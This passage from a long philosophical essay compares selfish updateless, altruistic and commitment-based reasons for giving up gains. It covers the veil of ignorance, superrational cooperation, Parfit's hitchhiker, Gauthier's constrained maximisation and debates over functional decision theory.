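Anna gains from the insurance only because each extra dollar matters less to her than the last. If she valued every dollar equally, each plan would be worth ½ × (100 − g) + ½ × g = 50 to her, so she would have no reason to share, and the altruist would be indifferent too.

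If Ben's thinking is unrelated to Anna's, the selfish updateless Anna keeps everything, as she did with the uncorrelated stranger. The altruist still gives $50, because she never needed Ben's choice to match hers.

The two Annas also judge the gift differently when they make it. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* points out that doing the updateless thing means, to a first approximation, doing something bad by one's current lights. The selfish Anna does this when she shares, since by her updated probabilities she would do better to keep the money. Sharing is good by the altruistic Anna's current lights, because it raises the total from 10 to 14.14.

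### What the agreement depends on

The selfish Anna shares only when three conditions hold. Her prior must date from before she knew who would get the money, Ben's choice must be correlated with hers, and the stakes must be roughly symmetrical, so that she stood to gain about as much from his generosity as he does from hers. The altruist gives $50 even when these conditions fail.

An agent whose prior already includes the result of the toss keeps the money, because the choice of prior determines what counts as an observation. A lopsided prior has a milder effect. If the coin had a 75% chance of favouring Anna, keeping everything would give her an expected utility of 7.5, compared with 7.07 for splitting equally. If both had to follow the same rule, she would prefer that the winner give $10, while Ben would prefer $90. They can't work out which rule they would both arrive at just from knowing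 that they think alike.

The correlation can also be partial. Suppose that with probability r Ben would give whatever Anna would give, and that otherwise he would keep everything. Anna's plan is then worth ½ × √(100 − g) + ½ × r × √g, and her best gift is 100r²/(1 + r²) dollars. This is $50 at r = 1, $20 at r = ½, and about a dollar at r = 0.1. A selfish agent therefore gives rapidly less as the other person becomes less likely to choose as she does.

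Splitting can be the better policy for Anna even if Ben's prize would have been much smaller than her $100. Suppose the choice is between splitting whatever one gets and keeping it. If Anna wins, splitting lowers her utility by 10 − 7.07 = 2.93. Half of Ben's prize has to give her more utility than that, so his prize must be above about $17.

The selfish Anna also never has to compare Ben's welfare with her own. If any given sum meant twice as much to Ben as to her, the altruist would give him $80 instead of $50, but the selfish Anna's calculation wouldn't change, because it doesn't include Ben's satisfaction.

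### Behind the veil of ignorance

Political philosophers have long combined self-interest and ignorance to argue for fairness. John Rawls proposed in 1971 that just principles for a society are those its members would choose in an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides each person's class, talents and generation. They need not be generous to choose fairly, because they can't favour themselves without knowing who they are.

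Two economists had already used a similar device, William Vickrey in 1945 and John Harsanyi in 1953. An observer compares distributions of income without knowing which income is hers, and gives herself an equal chance of landing in each position. With n people, each position has a probability of 1/n, so her expected utility is

(1/n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

which is the average utility of the society. A self-interested choice under equal chances thus ranks societies as an average utilitarian would. When the number of people is fixed, a total utilitarian would rank them the same way. Anna's coin toss is the case with n equal to 2.

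Rawls reached a different conclusion because he thought the people behind the veil had no objective grounds for assuming an equal chance of being anybody. He thought they should follow the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best. This led him to the difference principle, which judges inequalities by how well the worst-off people do. *Original position arguments* describes a later variant that compares the second worst-off when the worst-off do equally well, and so on upwards. Amartya Sen had objected that the original principle is indifferent to some changes that help one person and harm nobody.

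Under both rules, Anna and Ben should split the $100, but the rules require different transfers if sharing is wasteful. Suppose that three quarters of every dollar handed over is lost. Someone who maximises expected utility plans to give $20, which leaves the winner with $80 and the loser with $5, for an average utility of 5.59. Maximin requires the winner to give $80, so that each ends up with $20, for a utility of 4.47. That is less than the 5 that each could expect if nobody shared. Rawls meant his principles for the basic institutions of a society, not for small gambles, but the example shows how much expected utility the rule can sacrifice. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, objected that Rawls's theory would force us to discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone who enjoys good fortune, including good health or talent. In this example,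 the winner gives up a further $60 so that the loser can have another $15.

An updateless agent maximises expected utility, as Harsanyi's impartial observer does, but this alone doesn't establish Harsanyi's conclusion. Mongin (2001), in *The impartial observer theorem of social ethics*, finds that the conclusion depends on an equal chance of being each person and on uniform "extended preferences", both of which are problematic. An extended preference ranks being one person in one situation against being another person in another, such as whether it is better to be Anna with $50 or Ben with $80. If observers differ in these rankings, each gets a different weighted sum, and there is no single standard for society.

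Anna needed no extended preferences for the coin toss because she was Anna whichever way it fell, and she judged both results by her own tastes. But behind the veil, she has to judge Ben's life as it would be for someone with Ben's tastes.

### A lottery that nobody held

*“Counterfactual mugging” a.k.a. “charity”* (2018) imagines a poor person asking a rich one for money. The poor person explains that before God decided which of them would be rich, they had resolved to give charity if rich, on condition that the other would have done the same. They then ask whether the rich person will give anyway. The post treats this argument as most of the way to Rawls's veil of ignorance, but acknowledges that it skips some complications, such as whether the poor person can predict the other's thoughts.

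God's decision plays the part of the coin, and the resolution links the two people's choices. If the story is true, a selfish updateless agent may have a good reason to pay. Someone asking for money in the street usually can't tell such a story. No one drew lots and neither person resolved anything, so the only argument left is "you might have been me".

This could be a remark about Anna's fortunes. Her family might have lost its money, and Ben's might have made some. If her prior gives such histories a fair probability, and if Ben would have helped her in them because he reasons as she does, she should take them into account. How much she should give depends on her estimates of those two probabilities, both of which may be low. For instance, it may be very unlikely that Anna would have been born several centuries later and still have been Anna in any sense she cares about.

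To take the remark literally, though, Anna would have to suppose that she had been Ben, with his parents, his body and his tastes. An updateless agent's prior is over complete histories, which don't include which person is "I", so it can't give a probability to having been Ben.

An agent with fixed self-interest doesn't become impartial by going back to a prior so early that it doesn't yet know who it is, because it will promote Anna's welfare whoever it turns out to be. Uncertainty about its identity leads to impartiality only if the agent wants the best for whoever it turns out to be, and then averages over the candidates. But an agent that adopts that average as its utility function has become an impartial altruist, and it will share the $100 even if it updates on everything it learns.

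A decision theory can therefore require an agent to keep counting the possibilities in its prior, but not to include the possibility of having been someone else or to care about what that person would have wanted. People may still have a moral reason to imagine themselves in each other's place. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that even the disagreement over probabilities behind the veil comes from different moral ideals rather than a technical dispute about decision theory. On his account, Rawls's model represents autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's represents an ideal of impersonality. The decision to go behind the veil at all can also be attributed to moral ideals rather than decision theory.

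Correlated choice can help once people are already behind the veil. Theories that derive justice from what self-interested parties would choose there have well-known difficulties with justice between generations. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2025) proposes that the parties should choose by the news value of their decision, as EDT does, rather than by what it causes. A generation's decision to save for its successors can't cause its ancestors to have saved, but if the generations think alike, it is evidence that they did.

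### Helping agents who want something else

Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) applies correlated choice to agents who share neither a world-view nor a goal. It starts from a game that Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people who think alike, and who care only about their own bank balances, must each answer C or D without communicating. Answering C gives each of the other nineteen $2, and answering D gives oneself $5. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by answering D, but each player gets $38 if everyone answers C and only $5 if everyone answers D. An agent who takes her answer as evidence of the others' answers will choose C.

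Hofstadter called this way of reasoning "superrationality". When he tried a game of this kind on his friends, fourteen defected and six cooperated, some of them for unrelated reasons. Oesterheld concludes that people who take the argument seriously don't correlate strongly with the average person, and he doubts that superrationality matters much between people on Earth. He expects it to matter in a universe so large that most of its inhabitants can never affect one another. If one's own cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion distant agents cooperates by one percentage point, one should expect ten million more of them to cooperate.

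These agents may want very different things. In one of Oesterheld's examples, an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can do either 1 more unit of good by her own standard or 100 units by the standards of distant agents who value art, science or happy lives. Elsewhere, an agent who values interesting art lives among plenty of both art and suffering, and could easily relieve the suffering. If the two reason alike and each serves the other's aim, both do better by their own standards. Neither has to value the other's aim for its own sake.

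How far an agent should go depends on the strength of the correlation. In a simple exchange between two agents, let b be what one can secure for oneself and B what one can give the other. Cooperating is better by the standards of EDT if

B > b / [P(C given C) − P(C given D)]

where P(C given C) is the probability that the other cooperates given that one cooperates oneself, and P(C given D) is the probability that it does so given that one defects. Under perfect correlation, any B above b is enough. If each is 80% likely to do what the other does, B has to be at least five thirds of b.

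With perfect correlation and symmetrical positions, an agent's own values get no priority over those of the agents it cooperates with. Oesterheld argues more generally that all of them should maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utility functions. He distinguishes this from caring about others, though it resembles impartial altruism, and compares it to the behaviour of an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who acts like a devout Catholic because her neighbours punish anyone who doesn't. It also differs from altruism in who gets help, because superrational reasons extend only to agents who reason superrationally. They provide no reason to help young children, animals or the many philosophers who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, all of whom Oesterheld says he cares about anyway.

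The basic argument doesn't depend on updatelessness. Oesterheld notes that it works in most decision theories that take correlation into account, including EDT. In Anna and Ben's game, the loser had nothing to give, so the winner's generosity could be rewarded only in the world where the coin had landed the other way. In Hofstadter's game, all twenty people have something to give in the actual world, so an EDT agent can update on everything it knows and still treat its own choice of C as evidence that the other nineteen will choose C.

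Updatelessness matters when an agent learns too much. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads each player's card and reliably reports that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. Answering C then earns $2 and answering D earns $7, so an EDT agent defects. Nearly all the players defect because each hears a similar report. Updateless players would have a policy of answering C whatever the postal worker told them, and each would earn $38.

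Learning one's position can do the same damage. In another of his games, people stand in a long line, and each can either give the next person $5 or take $2. Someone who doesn't know her place in the line probably has a predecessor who thinks as she does, so she gives. If everyone knows their place, the first person has no predecessor and takes the $2. The second can foresee this and takes $2 too, and by the same reasoning so does everyone after them. In a line of 100 updateless people whose prior makes every place equally likely, a policy of giving is worth 0.99 × 5 = $4.95 to each, compared with $2 for taking. The first person then gives up $2 even though she knows that nobody is before her to give her $5, much like the agent who pays Omega.

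Updatelessness can also change the terms on which agents cooperate. Two people will each control part of a machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake, and they don't yet know which. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each will be able to send one unit of cake to themselves or 1.2 units to the other. If a unit of the less-liked flavour is worth 1 and both flavours are equally likely, the plans compare as follows:

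| Plan | Value to the one who prefers the flavour made | Value to the other | Average before they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps their own | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Each sends to the other | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Both send to whoever prefers the flavour | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

Updateless agents follow the last plan, even though the one who prefers strawberry gets nothing if the machine makes vanilla. If they update first, that agent has no reason to accept the plan. The two can still agree to send each other cake, since 1.2 is more than 1, so updating reduces their gains from cooperation but doesn't eliminate them.

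The weights in Oesterheld's sum raise the same difficulty. He finds it reasonable, from an original position, to give everyone's utility function equal weight, and he thinks updatelessness makes this more appealing because updateless agents choose from a similar point of view. But if a millionaire and a beggar with different aims weight both sets of aims equally, the millionaire devotes half her resources to the beggar's aims and gets little in return, so she has no self-interested reason to agree if she knows she is the millionaire. Oesterheld looks instead for weights that give every participant the same expected gain, but he hasn't settled how to measure that gain. He doubts that new information would shift such weights much in practice, because no one is likely to learn enough about distant civilisations to know who gains most from the bargain.

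## Giving up a gain for self-interested reasons

An agent can also give up money purely out of self-interest, because it benefits from being the kind of agent that would give it up. Parfit's hitchhiker needs to be such an agent to get a lift. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines that his car has broken down in a desert at midnight and that the only other driver there has stopped. He can't pay on the spot, so he promises the driver a large reward once he is home. But he can't lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Paying once he was home would be worse for him, so he knows he wouldn't do it. The driver can tell, so Parfit gets no lift and spends the night in the desert.

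Parfit argues that the stranded man can't simply decide to keep his promise, even though that decision would get him home, because he can't decide to do what he knows he won't do. To promise sincerely, he would have to be someone who sometimes acts against his own interests.

In later versions the hitchhiker's life is at stake. Suppose Anna, who cares only about herself, values her life at $1,000,000. A driver who reads faces will rescue her only if he judges that she will pay him $100 in town.

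| Anna's policy once she is safe | Driver always right | Driver right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $999,900 | $599,940 |
| Refuse | $0 | $400,000 |

Paying is the better policy if the driver is right more than about 50.0025% of the time. *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out that the problem arises even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces.

In town, however, Anna is safe whatever she does next, and paying just costs her $100. If she follows CDT, she refuses, and because she can foresee this in the desert, she can't honestly say that she will pay. She also refuses if she follows EDT, because she already knows that the driver rescued her, so keeping the money is no longer evidence against being rescued.

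### Four reasons to pay

An altruistic Anna may pay because she cares about the driver, but her concern has to be fairly strong. If she values his dollars at half the value of her own, paying is worth −100 + 50 = −50 to her, and under the ordinary rule of choice she keeps the money. She pays if the $100 does him more good than it does her and she weighs their welfare equally.

A selfish Anna can pay because she has bound herself. In the desert she might sign a contract that costs her $1,000 if she fails to pay the driver. In town she compares losing $100 with losing $1,000, and the ordinary rule recommends paying. Meacham distinguishes this kind of binding, which gives an agent an extra option, from binding by willpower, which lets her carry out whatever she planned. He points out that willpower can't help someone who follows standard decision theory, because she would no longer be following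 the theory if she carried out a plan it forbids.

The philosopher David Gauthier offered a third explanation with his theory of constrained maximisation, set out most fully in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). As Darwall summarises it in *Rational Agent, Rational Act* (1986), people who can make a mutually beneficial agreement in a prisoner's dilemma should keep it, and in every other situation they should maximise their own utility. Gauthier claimed that this theory of rational conduct is correct as well as useful to believe. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, separates the argument into two steps. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, because this brings the most utility one can get in dealing with them. Second, once someone has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

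Parfit objected to the first step because he thought it would be even better to seem trustworthy and break promises in secret. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to get away with this. How translucent they need to be depends on the stakes. Suppose drivers believe an honest hitchhiker 95% of the time. Honesty is then worth 0.95 × 999,900 = $949,905 to Anna, and lying is better only if drivers believe the lie more than 94.99% of the time. But in an everyday agreement where the other person's help is worth $150 to her and her own part costs $100, honesty is worth only 0.95 × 50 = $47.50, and lying is better if it works more than about 32% of the time. Gauthier's argument is therefore much stronger for the desert case than for most of the agreements he wanted it to cover.

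Finally, an updateless Anna pays because paying is the better policy under a prior that doesn't assume she has been rescued. She can work this out for the first time in town. Suppose she fainted before the driver arrived and never formed any intention about paying. A driver who could only read intentions couldn't predict what she would do, but one who knew how she thinks could still predict that she would pay.

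| Explanation | What Anna values | When she settles on paying | Earlier commitment needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | The driver's welfare and her own | In town | No |
| Binding commitment | Her own welfare | In the desert | Yes |
| Constrained maximisation | Her own welfare | When she acquires the disposition | Yes, an agreement and a disposition to keep it |
| Updateless choice | Here, only her own welfare | In town, if she hasn't already | No |

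### Two survivors who both pay

*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a LessWrong post by Silas Barta, compares the first and last of these explanations. In his version, Omega finds the hitchhiker near death and saves only someone who will give it one cent afterwards. Under the first explanation, a survivor pays because she values Omega having the cent more than keeping it herself. Under the last, she values only her own benefit, but only people whose decision rule leads them to pay survive to face the choice. Barta considers the two explanations observationally equivalent and prefers the last, because the first requires the extra and rather odd assumption that she cares about Omega's finances.

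When a survivor pays the driver who rescued her, an observer who sees only the payment can't tell whether she is an altruist who values his dollars above her own or a selfish updateless agent. They act differently if the driver would have rescued her whether or not she would pay: the altruist still pays him, but the selfish updateless agent keeps her money.

An altruist and a selfish updateless agent also respond differently to the price. Suppose Anna has $200, the driver has nothing, and each values an amount of money at its square root. If Anna is an altruist who counts his welfare equally with her own, she wants to give him $100, whether he asked for $50 or $100. If she is selfish and updateless, she gives exactly what he asked for. If he asks for $150, the altruist would rather give only $100 once she is in town, since √100 + √100 = 20 and √50 + √150 is about 19.3. If she updates, the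 driver foresees that she won't pay the full $150 and leaves her in the desert. He rescues the selfish updateless Anna because he foresees that she will pay it.

The survivors also differ in what they hope for when they have no decision to make. If they hear years later that the driver has won a lottery, the altruist is pleased, but the selfish survivor has no reason to be.

Barta extends the contrast to parents, with natural selection in Omega's role. He suggests that parents may value only themselves but follow decision rules that favour their children, because only such rules have survived over the generations. He says he means to show how closely this sort of self-interest matches the behaviour people praise as moral, not to be cynical about parents. The first commenter on his post objected that parents plainly include their children's welfare in their utility functions. The lottery test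 supports the commenter, since most parents are glad to hear that a grown child abroad is happy, even when they had nothing to do with it.

The same commenter explained the hitchhiker differently, saying that evolution gave people a more or less ordinary decision rule but made them bad liars who dislike breaking promises. The hitchhiker promises to pay, the driver judges from her body language that she means it, and she pays because breaking her word would feel worse than losing the money. This probably describes most real hitchhikers better than either of Barta's theories. But it doesn't cover Barta's example, in which the hitchhiker and Omega never speak and she has no promise to break.

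Wolfgang Schwarz also prefers to change the agent's values and keep the decision rule. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he discusses a woman and her clone who each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. If the woman cares about the clone's sentence as much as her own, confessing never helps. If the clone stays silent, her silence makes their combined sentence 2 years instead of 10, and if the clone confesses, the total is 10 years either way. Schwarz says that to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares about others.

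A selfish person could have self-interested reasons to become such an agent. If Anna knew she was going to be stranded, she might take a pill that made her care about drivers. Her reasons for taking it would be selfish, but by the time she paid, she would be acting for the driver's sake. An updateless Anna would pay without this change and would still be as selfish as she was in the desert.

### Paying for a benefit that never came

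The hitchhiker at least got her life in return for her $100. In counterfactual mugging, once the coin has landed tails, Omega has given Anna nothing and never will. She may also not have heard of Omega's game before the toss, in which case she made no agreement to keep. An updateless agent pays in both cases. Whether Gauthier's theory supports paying in both depends on the version.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, traces how the theory changed under criticism. Gauthier's early principle was that it is rational to act on a disposition if one acquired it in the reasonable belief that it would make one's life go better. He later required that one still have reason to believe that acquiring it did so. Parfit thought that further cases would push him to a third principle, on which one must have reason to believe that having the disposition is making one's life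 go better now. The three can be applied to both problems:

| It is rational to act on a disposition if… | Supports paying the driver in town? | Supports paying Omega after tails? |
|---|---|---|
| one reasonably expected to benefit from acquiring it | Yes | Only if one acquired it beforehand for that reason |
| one still has reason to think that acquiring it was beneficial | Yes, it saved her life | No, it has only cost her $100 |
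| one has reason to think that having it is beneficial now | No, unless it happens to be earning something else | No |

Only the principle Gauthier gave up can support paying Omega, and even that principle requires that the agent acquired the disposition for the right reason. The updateless rule is simply to follow the policy that is best under the prior. It therefore fits the description "giving up a gain because the disposition is in one's interest" quite well in the desert case, but much less well after Omega's coin lands tails. After tails, the person who pays knows that the disposition has not served her interests. She can say only that it served them on average over both results.

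### Good dispositions that lead to bad acts

The case that led Gauthier to retreat is set on a desert island. Parfit's only companion has a bomb and a reliable disposition to carry out threats. He uses these to make Parfit his slave. Both men are transparent, so Parfit can free himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. His companion would then know that threatening him is pointless. Parfit makes the change, but the other man forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit's new disposition leads him to ignore the threat, and they die.

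Parfit considers it rational to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it, which he calls "rational irrationality". Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring the threat was rational, then moved to the second principle in the table because the disposition has turned out badly. Parfit then changed the story so that the disposition has already saved the threatened man's life once, and a rescue party has just landed, so he will be free if he hands over the coconut. Under the second principle, refusing is still rational. The third principle avoids this result, but it also no longer makes it rational for the hitchhiker to pay, since her trustworthiness has already got her the ride by the time she reaches town.

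An updateless islander can't avoid this problem as Gauthier did. Suppose he values freedom at 100, slavery at 10 and death at 0, and someone known to ignore threats still has a 1% chance of being threatened. Under the prior, ignoring threats has an expected value of 99, while giving in has a value of 10. If he is threatened anyway, he keeps the coconut and dies. His supporters have to accept his death as a possible result of a policy that usually leaves him free.

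Another of Parfit's cases is a weaker objection to the updateless rule than to Gauthier's. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him and the robber has to leave. Until the drug wears off, the man also burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit stipulates that the robber saw him take the drug and knew its effects, so the burning achieves nothing. Gauthier still counts it as rational because it results from an advantageous disposition. But an updateless agent rates acts by what depends on them. The robber's decision depends on the drug and not on the manuscripts, so a policy that includes burning them is worse. Anna's case is different because the driver's decision depends on whether she will pay.

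This also affects an argument about nuclear deterrence. David Lewis held that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to do so if deterrence failed. Gauthier replied that the acts a rational policy requires can't themselves be irrational. Parfit answered that such policies require only the intention or disposition, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects. Parfit's answer seems right about a driver who only reads Anna's present intentions, because she could in principle intend to pay and change her mind later. It is less convincing about a driver who accurately predicts what she will do, because she can't count on the driver predicting that she will pay unless she does pay.

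Parfit also objected to arguing for a theory of rationality from the benefits of believing it, and credited one form of the objection to the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Suppose ordinary self-interest recommends that we adopt Gauthier's theory. If ordinary self-interest is the true theory of rationality, Gauthier's is false, because the two conflict. If it isn't true, its recommendation is no evidence for Gauthier's theory. The same difficulty faces the common argument that updateless choice is rational because a causal agent would convert to it if possible. The argument shows that conversion is useful to an agent who expects predictors. Showing that paying in town is rational requires a further premise about how to judge acts, which the critics reject.

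### Blackmail, a bomb and the word "rational"

Schwarz objects to functional decision theory (FDT) on similar grounds. In Schwarz's example, someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never be in such a position again. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since the person is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be.

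The recommendation depends on how accurate the blackmailer is. Suppose ruin costs $1,000,000 and anyone who would pay is sure to get a demand. A policy of paying then costs $1. A policy of refusing has an expected cost of $1,000,000 times the chance that the blackmailer approaches a refuser by mistake, so it is better only if that chance is below one in a million. If the blackmailer makes this mistake one time in a thousand, the updateless choice is to pay. But Schwarz can make the blackmailer as accurate as he likes, and he objects to refusing even then.

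He concedes that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes, in a world like ours, if they followed FDT, because fewer of them would face blackmail. But he replies that the result depends on how one measures success, since among people already facing a demand, those who pay do better. He prefers to compare theories across decision problems regardless of how the agents got into them, though he admits that he can't prove this is the better test.

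A LessWrong user called dxu replied that the person facing the demand may not be real, but only part of the blackmailer's prediction of what would happen. In that case, the person's refusal determines whether the blackmailer ever makes a real demand. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. If dxu means only that the outcome depends on what one would do in situations that may never arise, Schwarz understands the claim but sees no argument that it matters for rational choice.

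One of Schwarz's objections to FDT resembles Barta's theory of parenthood. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them, even though he already exists and they would make him miserable. A commenter objected that this requires an endless line of ancestors who all reasoned the same way. Schwarz replied that he had meant the connection to be only probable, which removes the contradiction.

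A LessWrong debate between the users omnizoid and Heighn narrowed the disagreement further. *The omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1* opened it with Heighn's defense of FDT. One case they discussed was Bomb, a problem from the philosopher Will MacAskill in which an agent must take one of two boxes. She can see a live bomb in the left box, and taking the right box costs $100. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because it forecast that she would take the right box. Unless she values her life at more than about $100 trillion trillion, FDT recommends that she take the left box and die, because under the prior that policy almost always saves $100.

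One reader suggested that a causal agent needn't lose even the $100. She takes the left box unless it has a bomb in it, so either forecast would come true, and a kind predictor could leave that box empty. This works if the predictor forecasts what she will actually do. If it forecasts what she would do on seeing a bomb, it will predict that she takes the right box and put a bomb in the left.

In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid grants that agents who take one box in Newcomb's problem are better off on average, and says nobody disputes this. He thinks decision theory is about what it is rational to do, not what kind of agent one would like to be. A later instalment, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, lists as the first point in dispute whether these two things can differ.

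A commenter proposed dropping the word "rational" and asking what one is trying to achieve. The commenter thought FDT clearly wins if it makes people better off while CDT lets them write in their diaries how rational they are. *Functional Decision Theory Not Even Wrong Also Wrong* repeated the same complaint about FDT, and another reader accused its author of trying to win the argument by definition. Dropping the word makes the dispute clearer but doesn't settle it. Both sides agree that people who would pay the driver are more likely to get out of the desert, and that Anna will be $100 richer tonight if she keeps the money. If her goal once she is in town is to have more money from then on, she should keep it.

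### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do

Academic philosophers have debated much of this under the name "binding". Meacham discusses Satan's Apple, a puzzle with no predictor and no second person. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, within two minutes. The first piece is worth ½ to her, the next ¼, and so on, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she loses 10. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up at −9. She could have had nearly the whole apple, without the penalty, by stopping after a hundred pieces.

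The defence offered by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, that Eve's only trouble is her inability to bind herself, amounts in Meacham's view to saying that she would be fine in some other situation. It would be a good defence if no decision rule could help an agent who can't bind herself, but some can. His own example is cohesive decision theory, under which an agent does what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. It rates a complete strategy CS by

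CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w), over all worlds w

where ic stands for her initial probabilities, taken on the supposition that she follows the strategy, and iu for her initial utilities. This is very close to the updateless rule, and Meacham is explicit that it requires no plan, foresight, willpower or earlier commitment. He contrasts it in this respect with Gauthier's later work and with related proposals by Michael Bratman and Edward McClennen.

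Several people asked him why an agent should use her old probabilities, as the commenter on Nesov's post did. He replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's present probabilities, the question assumes that standard decision theory is right. He defends cohesive theory because it gives more intuitive answers in cases like Eve's, though he admits that it also has odd results. For instance, under the theory, an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar should go there even if she is nearly certain that she will drink, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

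The formula also uses the agent's initial utilities, so following it can mean disregarding what she now wants. Suppose someone starts out caring only about the happiness of sentient beings and comes to care only about money. Under this version of the theory, she should keep spending her money on other people's happiness. Meacham gives a second version that uses her current utilities and an estimate of her initial probabilities, under which she should keep the money. Under either version, a consistently selfish Anna should pay the driver.

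### Cooperating with one's past self

A more conciliatory proposal is to use "rational" as the critics do. Decision theory then describes which acts are rational, and paying the driver isn't one of them. Updateless choice belongs to a separate study of commitments. Committing in advance would often have been good, so a person can resolve to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. When she later pays the driver, or even takes the box with the bomb, she is keeping a commitment her past self made. She may fully agree that the act makes no sense from her present point of view, much as someone gets up at six because she told herself the night before that she would.

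This makes the behaviour easier to imagine in a human, but it leaves open why Anna pays once she is in town. If she values loyalty to her past self at more than $100, that loyalty has become part of her utility function. Like the hitchhiker who hates breaking promises, she could then pay even while following the ordinary rule. If she gives loyalty no value and pays anyway, she is following an updateless rule, even if she calls it loyalty.

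Self-interest also gives Anna only a limited reason to make the resolution. If she is a causal decision theorist when she makes it, she benefits from its effect on later predictions. A forecast from last year is already fixed, so that benefit gives her no reason to pay when a request is based on it. To pay then, she needs to care about what would have been good for her before she made the resolution. The updateless rule includes that concern from the start, but a selfish agent who judges her acts by what they cause has no reason to add it.
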